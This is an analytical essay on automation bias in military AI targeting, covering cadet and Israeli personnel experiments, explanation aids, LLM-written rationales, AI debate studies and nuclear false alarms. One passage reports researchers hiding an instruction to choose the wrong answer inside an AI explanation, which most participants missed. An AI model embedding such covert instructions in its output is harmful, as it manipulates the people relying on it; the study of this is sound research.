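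The formula also makes the civilians' choices look more reasonable. They did barely better than chance during practice, even with no time limit and immediate feedback, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to those of an apparently well-tested algorithm. Their higher rate of following wrong advice may partly reflect how hard they found the task.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described on screen as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent of the time when it was described as still being tested. For civilians the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The paper's tables give overall rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that the cadets wanted a justification before trusting an adviser. That is probably right,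 although the advice was equally bad under both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

West Point teaches its students about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets also differ from the civilian students in how they are selected and perhaps in how seriously they take a military task, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. The civilians answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI widely known. In the statistical model, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice. A model designed to detect a steady rise or fall could miss the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, but the result does not directly support the idea that knowledge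 of AI protected the cadets.

### Israeli personnel and the decision to strike

Deciding to bomb a building with people inside is very different from identifying an aircraft in a picture. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross studied something closer to that decision in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The researchers built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and asked participants whether they would approve strikes. Some participants received the intelligence from the system, and others from human analysts.

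*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description, left open whether officers would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because AI has limits and nobody is clearly accountable for its mistakes.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike on the advice of human intelligence officers than on that of an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). This fits earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose.

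In the second experiment, participants also saw some of the information behind the recommendation. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the study's abstract, and a reader commenting there put the amount at three items of source data for each strike. With this information, the gap between the AI and the human analysts disappeared. Shandler and his colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully.

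That interpretation is plausible, but an approval rate doesn't show whether the decisions were correct. In an invented example, 20 of 100 proposed strikes would be mistakes. Officers approve 90 of the strikes when a human analyst proposes them and 80 when the software does, so by the measure in these experiments they are averse to the algorithm. If the 80 include all 20 mistakes, the officers have rejected only justified strikes. If the 20 they reject are the 20 mistakes, they have judged every strike correctly. Extra source data that raised approval from 80 back to 90 would help in the first case, by adding ten justified strikes, and do harm in the second, by adding ten mistaken ones.

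For the same reason, the experiments cannot rule out rubber-stamping. Shereshevsky says he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, which in their design means participants did not defer to the AI more than to people. They may still have deferred too much to both. According to the same comment on Schneier's blog, men, politically conservative participants and those who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, part of the variation in approvals came from the reviewers and not from the evidence about the target.

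The findings count against a common assumption in legal and ethical writing that officers will trust a recommendation more because a machine produced it. Shereshevsky complains that scholars have repeated this assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He also cautions that his own result comes from one study with clear limitations.

### Why a targeter might keep clicking "accept"

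The artillery targeter in Katrina Manson's account of Maven, who kept clicking "accept", seems to be a different kind of person. Israeli officers gave similar testimony about Lavender. These are a few people's recollections, but they are hard to dismiss because they describe real systems used over a long period, which no experiment described here does.

One difference is the track record. The aircraft task had ten trials, no feedback after the practice round and advice that was wrong half the time. Nobody could learn to depend on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A system that is right 98 per cent of the time will produce 50 correct recommendations in a row with probability

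0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

More than a third of the targeters using it would therefore find no mistakes in their first 50 checks. A targeter who then stops checking is responding reasonably to what he has seen, but he will probably approve the first mistake that appears.

He may not even have seen that much. If nobody tells him after the strike what was at the coordinates, he can't tell a bad recommendation from a good one. His confidence would then come from a lack of complaints rather than a record of success.

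Repetition could also wear down the caution that the Israeli experiments found. A participant deciding a few imaginary strikes can think about each one, but a targeter near the end of a shift has less attention left. RUSI suggests that fatigue is one likely reason for the hurried reviews that Israeli officers described, along with automation bias and pressure to produce targets. An officer who rejects an AI's proposal in a survey might therefore approve a similar one at work after reviewing dozens that day.

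The kind of target also matters. Participants in the Israeli experiments were most reluctant to follow the AI when many civilians might die. The difference between human and machine advice was presumably smaller for a gun in an empty field, and an artillery targeter may spend most of his time on such targets. If so, his clicking "accept" is consistent with the participants' reluctance. It would be more worrying if he clicked "accept" for a building in a town.

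Surveys can distort behaviour in either direction. Participants may want to seem careful because they know that researchers are watching, as another of Schneier's readers suggested. But their choices can't get anyone killed. A real officer could cause deaths by approving a bad strike or lose people on his own side by rejecting a good one, and it is difficult to guess which risk would weigh more with him.

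#### Policy and orders

Some acceptance of machine advice that looks like automation bias may instead result from policy. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues say that early reports that checks in Gaza lasted seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. An analysis published by Georgia Tech (2026) similarly concludes that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably explain excessive civilian deaths better than automation bias does.

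These accounts do not contradict the officers who spoke of 20 seconds. A commander can decide to accept one error in ten, and an officer under him can then spend 20 seconds on each name because his superiors see no purpose in a longer check. The officer would do this whether he trusted the software or despised it, so we can infer from his clicks the rule he is following but almost nothing about his beliefs. The Patriot crews were in a similar position, since they had learned to engage early.

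The right remedy depends on why an officer accepts bad recommendations. Training him to question software will help if he trusts it too much, but it will do little if his commander counts approved targets and asks him to explain each rejection. Kahn and colleagues accept that standing procedures could direct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they propose studying this through experiments with whole teams. Such experiments could give some teams a quota to meet and others none, while all of them use the same software with the same errors.

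The chain of command could also remove the caution that *Black Box Warfare* found. Participants knew whether a proposal came from a machine or from people, but a commander may not know, because his map shows only the word "confirmed". If commanders approve strikes more readily on human intelligence, careless approval of the software's guess by a subordinate could make them less cautious about it. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it. Researchers could test it by showing some participants an AI recommendation with an analyst's signature attached.

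#### More proposals, more strikes

Even officers who distrust an AI can approve many more strikes because of it. Shereshevsky imagines a human staff that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and a system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90 per cent of the staff's targets and only half of the system's, they would approve 90 strikes a year with the staff and 9,125 with the system.

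Shereshevsky considers this a deeper danger than automation bias. The law of war forbids some attacks but does not require armed forces to attack every lawful target, and they have often held back partly because they could not find or process more targets. He and Yuval Shany argue that software removes this limit, so destruction could grow enormously even if every decision were lawful. They propose, among other things, allowing strikes that rely on such systems only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. A military that wanted widespread destruction might also achieve much of it without software.

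The accounts are consistent if people are wary of an unfamiliar machine when they face a single grave decision, but stop checking a familiar one that has been right for weeks or that their superiors expect them to follow. No experiment here has tested both reactions in the same people. Researchers would have to give officers several hundred recommendations over several days, vary the system's accuracy between groups, and plant identical errors near the start and the end. If officers caught fewer of the late errors, and the decline was steeper with the more accurate system, the track record would be a good explanation. If the decline was the same for both systems, fatigue or boredom would be more likely.

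### How well people judge without the machine

Armed forces have a poor record without AI. According to the Georgia Tech analysis, many civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan died because of analytical mistakes and cultural biases within the US military. The Vincennes crew made their mistake even though their radar picture was correct. Critics sometimes compare AI targeting with an attentive officer who knows the area and has time to think, but armed forces do not always have such officers.

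Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* disputes the belief that people are inherently better than algorithms at identifying targets and avoiding harm to civilians. It argues that a last-moment override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's error in combat, because time is short, information is incomplete and the decision is often irreversible. In its view, human judgement is weakest under these conditions, which are also the ones that make people want a human in the loop.

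Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust expert intuition, concluded together in 2009 that it deserves trust under two conditions: the environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback. Firefighters and chess players can meet both conditions, but an air-defence officer who has never seen a real attack cannot, even after years in front of a screen. Exercises give her practice, but the Vincennes case suggests that they may also teach her to expect an attack.

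None of this proves that software would do better. Well-known disasters are a biased sample of human decisions, because nobody investigates the thousands of airliners that crews correctly left alone. They are also a biased sample of what machines can do, since the Patriot errors happened in the same wars. A fair comparison would have people alone, software alone and people using software judge the same cases, each with a known right answer. The aircraft task could have provided this comparison, but its AI was designed to be right half the time, so its results don't show how well real software would do.

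The comparison also depends on what "alone" means. Without Maven, a commander would rely on a staff of analysts with telephones and printouts, not on intuition. The analysts would make errors too, and he would probably look at fewer targets. If the software is wrong about 5 per cent of 1,000 targets and the staff about 10 per cent of 100, the software has half the error rate but makes 50 mistakes to the staff's 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the extra targets needed attacking.

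A person can also have information that the software lacks, which an average accuracy rate doesn't reflect. The formula for disagreements assumes that every case is alike. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time and the officer 77 per cent, she should generally defer to it, but not when a patrol has just told her that the vehicle is a water tanker.

In both air-defence cases, someone could have found such evidence in time, or come close. David Carlson, commander of the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the approaching aircraft to be no threat. On the Vincennes, two altitude readings half a minute apart would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The Patriot crew had less information, because the Tornado did not answer and they had no good link to units with a wider view. They could have waited to see whether its path changed, but waiting might have killed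 them if it had been the missile shown on their screen.

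## Whether explanations and AI critics help people catch errors

The crew of the Vincennes had the aircraft's true altitude on a small display but still believed it was descending. Designers hope to prevent such mistakes by adding information to an answer, such as the reasons for it or an argument against it.

The officer with the drone video can illustrate the main aids. As before, the software labels the vehicle "missile launcher" with a score of 91 per cent, and she has two minutes, but now she suspects it is a water tanker. The screen contents and reading times in this example are invented.

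### Seven aids for one disputed vehicle

A confidence score takes about a second to read. It is calibrated if labels that score around 90 per cent are right about 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer can use a calibrated score to decide which labels to check. But it cannot expose a mistake that the software makes with high confidence, and a score of 91 per cent gives the reviewer little reason to check the label.

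Highlighting, the shading described earlier, takes a few seconds to read. It could show that a label rests on something irrelevant, such as a shadow on the road, but not that a tanker's cylinder was mistaken for a launcher's. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) repeats a well-known example of how little shading can reveal. In one photograph of a dog, the regions that supported the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as those that supported "transverse flute".

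A chart of weights shows how much each factor contributed, like the points for the cylinder, the eight wheels and the green paint in the formula described earlier. It takes perhaps 15 seconds to read. If she counts only six wheels in the video, she has found an error. She might also realise that the paint is worthless as evidence because every lorry in the region is green.

The software could instead report that the label would have been "water tanker" without the hatch at the rear. She could read this in five seconds and might need another 20 to find the hatch. If the "hatch" turns out to be a smear on the lens, she has good reason to reject the label.

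A written rationale might describe "an eight-wheeled chassis with a launch tube, moving under escort". She needs about 15 seconds to read it and longer to check it. Checking could reveal a factual mistake, such as an escort that doesn't appear in the video. She learns much less from a rationale without mistakes, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its output.

With links to source data, she can open the full video and earlier images of the same vehicle. She could easily spend both minutes reviewing them. But if footage from an hour ago shows the vehicle filling up at a well, she has direct evidence that the label is wrong. The links don't help if nobody filmed the vehicle earlier.

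Finally, a second AI could argue against the label. It might write that a tanker serves the town every morning and that the cab is the wrong shape for a launcher. Reading this takes half a minute, and checking it takes longer. The second AI could reveal evidence that the first model left out, but it probably wouldn't catch a mistake that both models learned from the same photographs.

### What counts as success

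An aid helps people catch errors if it reduces what Raees and Papangelis call "over-reliance" (accepting wrong advice) without increasing "under-reliance" (rejecting right advice). Greater trust or more approvals would not show this, so the source-data result from the Israeli experiments cannot settle whether people caught more errors.

Even better accuracy can be misleading. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *c* the share of right advice that a person accepts, and *w* the share of wrong advice that she accepts. If there are only two possible answers, her accuracy is

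a·c + (1 − a)(1 − w).

Suppose the software is right 90 per cent of the time, and an aid raises *c* from 0.80 to 0.90 and *w* from 0.40 to 0.60. Her accuracy rises from 78 to 85 per cent because she defers to the software more often, but she catches fewer of its errors, accepting six wrong labels in ten instead of four. Accepting every label would raise her accuracy further, to 90 per cent.

She now stops fewer of the software's mistakes than before, so a commander should not count her approval as protection against them, even if he is happy with that result. Researchers can find out whether an aid has this effect only if they include wrong advice in their experiments and report *c* and *w* separately. Many report only accuracy or trust.

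### From DARPA to the averages

Military researchers led much of the early work on explainable AI. Wood credits the field's growing visibility largely to projects run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The field aimed to build models that were easier to understand but no less accurate, and to enable people to understand those models, trust them appropriately and manage them well.

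Engineers can make an explanation faithful to the model without making it help people catch errors. They can show in a laboratory that a heatmap accurately marks the pixels that produced a label, but to learn whether the heatmap helps officers reject more wrong labels, they have to test officers using it. By 2023, experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors had given inconsistent results. Fok and Weld proposed that explanations help only when they make an answer easier to verify, as the maze example showed earlier. They add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation.

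On this theory, the officer should gain more from the footage of the well than from the heatmap.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) that people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved accuracy when people alone were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI alone was better. A person asked to catch an AI's mistakes is therefore most likely to make the result worse when the AI is very accurate.

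For generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found a larger loss, of 0.35 standard deviations, in their automated update. They also found that people with AI outperformed people alone by a wider margin in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This is probably the best statistical evidence for explanations, but it does not meet the standard because the comparison is with people who had no AI. The margin was also wider where the AI was more accurate than the people, so explanations could produce the same result simply by leading people to defer more to a good AI.

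The finding also comes from comparing experiments that differed in much more than whether they included explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory for that reason. They report no matching advantage for explanations when the person and the AI together are compared with the better of the two working alone. Having the person and the AI handle different parts of the task was associated with better results on both measures. In the officer's case, the software might search hours of video for vehicles while she identifies the few that matter.

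### Written reasons from language models

Language models have made written explanations easy to produce. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations improve decisions. The team, led from the US Army Research Laboratory, asked 320 online participants to predict whether students had passed a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Three quarters of the participants also saw the model's reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

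The reasons made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants who saw the neutral reasons followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. In an exploratory analysis, much of this added reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. The most persuasive texts also slowed decisions, and the real delay was longer than the measured one because timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

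Fok and Weld's theory fits this result well. The model based its explanations on the same facts that participants could already see in the table, so the explanations gave them no new evidence.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Copenhagen experiment in which participants had more evidence to consult. The 208 online participants assessed eight claims, with up to five minutes for each. An AI judged each claim true or false, and it was wrong half the time. All participants could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. They could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research, much as the officer can accept a label or ask for a closer look. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's degree of certainty, and a third saw neither.

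In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 participants to predict which university students would drop out. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some participants got no explanation, while others got highlighting, a bar chart or a text showing how much each fact about the student had counted in the AI's prediction.

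The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong advice. For the second experiment, "accepted" means that a participant switched to the AI's answer after first giving the opposite one.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren: no reasons | 73% | 36% | 37 |
| Warren: reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 |
| Warren: reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 |
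| Spillner: all participants | 48% | 34% | 14 |
| Spillner: text, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% | 3 |
| Spillner: text, experience with AI | 51% | 37% | 14 |

The three groups in Copenhagen were almost equally good at telling right advice from wrong, with no significant differences between them. The students' data are more worrying, because participants without experience of AI who read a text changed their minds nearly as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The text persuaded them but hardly helped them tell right advice from wrong.

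That comparison has weaknesses. Spillner's team tested texts and bar charts in a later round than the other conditions, with a different AI, and did not plan the analysis in advance. But other researchers have found the same problem. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people believed long, plausible explanations without examining them closely.

The texts also took the most time, although the highlighting and the bar chart contained the same kind of information. Compared with no explanation, highlighting roughly doubled the time participants spent on their second decision, the bar chart tripled it and the text quadrupled it. An officer with two minutes would do better to spend the extra time on the video.

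#### Where people looked

In the Copenhagen experiment, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen. This suggests that people may use links to source data, especially when the data are one click away. However, everyone had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how many more errors people caught because of them.

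Only 55 to 57 per cent of participants who saw written reasons opened all the documents, compared with 83 per cent of those who saw no reasons. Their decisions were about equally good, so the reasons may simply have saved them reading. But a headquarters that relied on the reasons could make a worse decision if they left out the one fact that matters, such as the date on the entry for the furniture workshop.

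Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants then treated statistics as a sign of reliability. Readers of an intelligence summary could do the same. "Seven vehicle movements in 48 hours" sounds more reliable than "lorries come and go", though both could come from the same doubtful informant.

People pay least attention to explanations when they already agree with the answer. Spillner's participants spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI had confirmed their first. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations. Of the participants who passed a standard attention test, 87 per cent missed the hidden instruction, and all of them had just seen the AI agree with them. Explanations are a poor defence against errors that the person shares with the AI. If the officer also mistakes the tanker for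 a launcher, she will probably not read far enough to find the missing escort.

#### Confidence scores

The Copenhagen experiment also shows why calibration matters. The researchers chose claims so that the AI's stated certainty was unrelated to whether it was right. Participants could not know this, and they used 63 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty but only 47 per cent of those with low certainty. Relying more on the high-certainty verdicts would have been sensible if the AI's stated certainty had been calibrated.

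*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids for high-stakes decisions. When participants could see the AI's confidence, they followed its advice more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. With other aids, people still tended to follow wrong advice. Of the aids in these experiments, displayed confidence comes closest to meeting the standard and is the fastest to read.

But engineers can calibrate a score only against cases with known answers. A score calibrated on summer photographs may be far too high for photographs taken in snow, and the officer would still see 91 per cent.

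### Critics and debates

An explanation from the software that made a recommendation usually supports it. A critic would at least show the officer another possibility, and in a debate she would hear both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Human judges without expertise chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. For another group, a single AI argued for one statement, which could be true or false, and the judges' accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after).

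Debate improved judges' accuracy substantially, but their final score of 57.6 per cent was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The percentages suggest that 92 people judged these debates, in which case 38 were right before reading and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, the final score is statistically compatible with guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the other group, so it had more room to improve.

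The debates corrected more judges than they misled, for a net gain of 15 correct judges. We cannot tell from the net gain alone how many judges gave up a right answer, which the standard also counts. The result was better when the researchers combined several judges' answers in a weighted vote, with a rise from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Replacing the human judges with AI did not reliably improve the results. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79.

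*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate better than a single AI advocate for helping people judge claims about COVID-19. When the single AI argued against a person's initial belief, average accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent. Among people with mainstream scientific views, who started out more accurate, it fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent.

Adding an AI critic to good software can make the person using it less accurate. A critic told to attack every label will usually argue for the wrong answer, because most of the labels are right. Suppose that 90 labels in 100 are right, and that the critic persuades an officer to reject five of the ten wrong ones and nine of the 90 right ones. She corrects five errors and introduces nine. With this mix of labels, the critic improves her accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to give in when it is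 right as when it is wrong.

The debates did not test how judges weigh a good argument against a record of being right 90 per cent of the time, which a judge in a headquarters would have to do. One side was always right and the other always wrong, and neither had such a record.

Debates also take a long time to read. Each side in Carro's experiment had three turns of up to 100 words, so a full debate could run to 600 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes two and a half minutes to read, and the officer has two. A commander choosing among forty targets in an hour could read one debate about a building near a school, but not one about each target. A more practical critic for the officer would raise only one objection that she can check on the spot, such as "the cab is in one piece". If she looks and the cab is in two pieces, she can dismiss the objection in seconds. These experiments did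 not test a critic limited to one short objection.

### Judging first and giving reasons

Designers can make the person think by changing the order of work instead of adding information. In a judge-first design, the officer identifies the vehicle herself before she sees the software's label. This keeps the label from shaping what she notices and creates a record of her own judgment. If she has written "tanker" and the software shows "launcher", she knows at once that there is a disagreement to resolve.

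Spillner and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, three designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. One of the three had people answer before they saw the AI's answer. In a study of medical imaging, people who answered first agreed with the AI less often. In another study, answering first improved performance.

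People who agree with an AI less often may be rejecting good advice, so less agreement is not a success in itself. Spillner's own participants all answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they kept a wrong answer in 52 per cent of the cases in which the AI had offered the right one. The longer they had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it. They may have become attached to an answer they had worked on, or had better reasons for it. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time.

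Thinking longer seems to have a similar double effect. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), when people took longer to decide, they were more likely to reject both wrong and right advice. That fails the strict standard, but it could still be worthwhile where one kind of error is much worse than the other.

Suppose the software labels 1,000 vehicles as launchers and is right about 900 of them. A judge-first rule cuts acceptance of wrong labels from 60 to 45 per cent and of right labels from 90 to 85 per cent. The officers would then spare 15 more harmless vehicles and let 45 more launchers go. If *C* is the harm of striking a harmless vehicle and *B* the benefit of destroying a launcher, the rule is worth having when

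15·C > 45·B, or C > 3B.

A commander might reject the rule in open desert but adopt it near a town. He would also have to consider the delay, since people under time pressure in the alien medicines experiment took about a third longer when they had to answer first.

Another method requires the person to write a reason before approving. The screen might show the question, "Apart from the label, what shows that this is a launcher?" If the officer can think only of the cylinder, she may realise that the object could just as well be a tanker. If answering takes 20 seconds, it uses more than a quarter of the 72 seconds a reviewer has for each recommendation in the earlier calculation, which assumed 1,000 recommendations an hour.

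The effect of asking for reasons depends on who has to give them. In the Copenhagen experiment, participants were asked for their reasons only if they declined the AI's verdict. That suited the researchers, who wanted to know why people had declined. But a headquarters that used the same form would make approval the easier choice. It should ask for reasons for approvals, or for both approvals and refusals.

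User acceptance matters because users can easily defeat either method. An officer who resents the judge-first step can enter "launcher" every time without looking, and one who has to give a reason can paste in the previous day's reason. Commanders could reduce the resentment by requiring these steps only for the most consequential targets. They could also check the logs for workarounds, since the same sentence beside 200 approvals is easy to spot.

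Neither method helps someone who has no basis for judging. A commander who sees only a symbol for the furniture workshop could write down his own view first, but it would be a guess.

### Whether soldiers need explanations

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public working online, but in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to fire a remotely controlled gun at a person who appeared, who might be carrying a rifle or a camera, for example. Some clips had labels like those computer-vision software produces, and these labels could be right or wrong.

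The labels made no significant difference to whether cadets made the correct decision. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With 81 cadets, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the same work by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. The experiment did not test explanations, but a soldier who can see a rifle probably has little use for either a label or an explanation, so any benefit from explanations would have to come in situations where she cannot see for herself.

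Wood doubts that explanations will help people catch errors. He argues that they are useful mainly to engineers, who can use them to find out why a system made a mistake and fix it. Nobody reads an unsupervised weapon's explanations during a mission, and a soldier supervising a weapon has little time to read them. An explanation short enough for her to read will leave out many of the factors behind the output, and she might need a computer scientist's training to understand a complete one.

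Wood also thinks explanations could do harm. Armed forces might treat explainability as a formality and then let people with general training operate systems they barely know. He thinks responsible use depends on soldiers who can predict when a system will fail, which they learn through thorough testing and long practice with that particular system. He assumes throughout that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid striking the wrong targets, even if that means missing more of the right ones.

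Wood's model is the handler of a military dog, who cannot read the dog's mind but knows from experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood's own dog, Buddy, sniffs in at least six ways, and Wood can tell when Buddy has found food because the sniffing becomes faster and more frantic. A stranger given the same explanation would not know how Buddy usually sniffs, and so would have nothing to compare it with.

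The experiments support Wood's doubts about explanations. Written reasons made people follow the AI more without helping them catch its errors, and few readers examined the reasons closely. The experiments provide much less evidence about his alternative, because hardly any participants had trained with the system they used. In Spillner's data, participants with experience of AI did better with written texts, which is consistent with Wood's view.

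The comparison with dogs has a weakness too. A handler may work with the same dog for years, but an update or a change of model, such as Maven's possible loss of Claude, can suddenly make a targeter's experience out of date. A handler also sees what the dog does next, while a targeter may not get that kind of feedback.

Wood accepts that training can't include every situation, and that a system may behave in new ways in situations it wasn't trained on. A critic could reply that a soldier in an unforeseen situation has no test record to rely on. Suppose engineers tested the vehicle software on 1,000 summer images and only ten winter ones, and it made one mistake in winter. The true error rate in winter could be below 1 per cent or above 40. If the officer has used the software only in summer, her own experience is no better a guide to how it works in snow.

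Wood could answer that she should not use the software in snow until somebody has tested it there. That is good advice in peacetime, but in a war she may have nothing else. She may also not recognise that the situation is new, because some changes, such as a new type of water tanker, are not as obvious as snow.

The reply is a good argument for giving her something to check, but it does not support every kind of explanation. A heatmap would be even less useful than usual, because she has never learned what the shading should look like in snow. The footage of the vehicle at the well would be as useful as in summer, since it is evidence about the vehicle, not the software. A short warning beside the score, such as "tested on ten winter images", would also be useful. She could read it in two seconds and would know not to rely on the 91 per cent.

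## Confirming a nuclear warning within minutes

The footage of the vehicle at the well helped the officer most because it did not come from the software she was checking. Nuclear-armed states have tried to give their leaders a similarly independent check. A second kind of sensor should detect the same missiles before anyone treats a warning as real. Somebody has to receive and understand that second report before the warheads land.

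### From launch to decision

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) puts the usual time from a missile's launch to its impact at less than 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast takes much less time. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that Soviet submarines off the East Coast could have destroyed the White House within six or eight minutes.

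In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch. Officers at a warning centre then judge whether the signal is real. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, wrote that they have about three minutes for a first assessment. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon. If the attack still looks real, the officers arrange a call with the president, and a briefer describes the attack and the prepared responses. The president chooses a response and proves his identity with a code, and the order goes to the launch crews.

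The president gets only a small part of the half-hour. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, wrote in his memoir *From the Shadows* that a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation after a Soviet launch. The earlier formula for deliberation time, d = T − p − e, shows how this can happen. Suppose a missile arrives after 25 minutes, detection, assessment and briefing take 10, and the launch crews need 8 to receive the order and get their own missiles away. The president then has

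25 − 10 − 8 = 7 minutes.

If a submarine fires from closer in and the missile arrives after 12 minutes, the time left for deciding is minus 6 minutes, so the president can't respond before impact even if he decides instantly. These stage times are invented, and real ones depend on where the missile is launched and whether the president is awake.

The deadline exists because leaders may want to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos. A country with submarines hidden at sea could retaliate hours later. American presidents have kept the option of launching under attack, but they are not required to use it.

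### Why two kinds of sensor

The American rule that two kinds of sensor should agree is called "dual phenomenology". The sensors must rely on different physical effects, usually heat for satellites and reflected radio waves for radars.

Heat sensors and radars make different mistakes. Sunlight glinting off high clouds can look like rocket exhaust to a heat sensor but doesn't affect radar. In 1960, echoes from the rising Moon set off a false missile warning at a new American radar in Greenland. A heat sensor would not have made that error, because the Moon gives off no rocket exhaust. Two satellites of the same design would provide much weaker confirmation, since one patch of bright cloud might cause a false alarm in both. The rule therefore requires independent confirmation, and it affects how confident the warning officers can be. It does not bind the president, who can decide on whatever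 information he has.

### How people caught three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and at several other command posts showed a large Soviet attack. Data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, and none had detected a missile.

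On 3 June 1980 the displays showed missiles again, in numbers that kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a failed computer chip, worth less than a dollar, in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. The routine test messages reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. This was probably the night an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, and told him of 220 missiles and then of 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

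In both cases the sensors worked, but an error arose in the computers that combined or relayed their data. Officers caught it because they could still check with the sensor sites directly.

Stanislav Petrov had less evidence to judge by. He was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Soviet radars could not yet have detected missiles launched from the United States. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he distrusted the new system and expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. The radars never confirmed the launches, and investigators attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds.

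Petrov explained his reasons in interviews years afterwards, and other officers stood between him and any launch, so the claim that he alone prevented a war is overstated. In the two American cases sensor evidence exposed the error, whereas Petrov relied at first on what he expected an attack to look like. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were terrible. An officer who had spent those weeks expecting a small first strike might have believed the same warning.

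### What an alarm is worth

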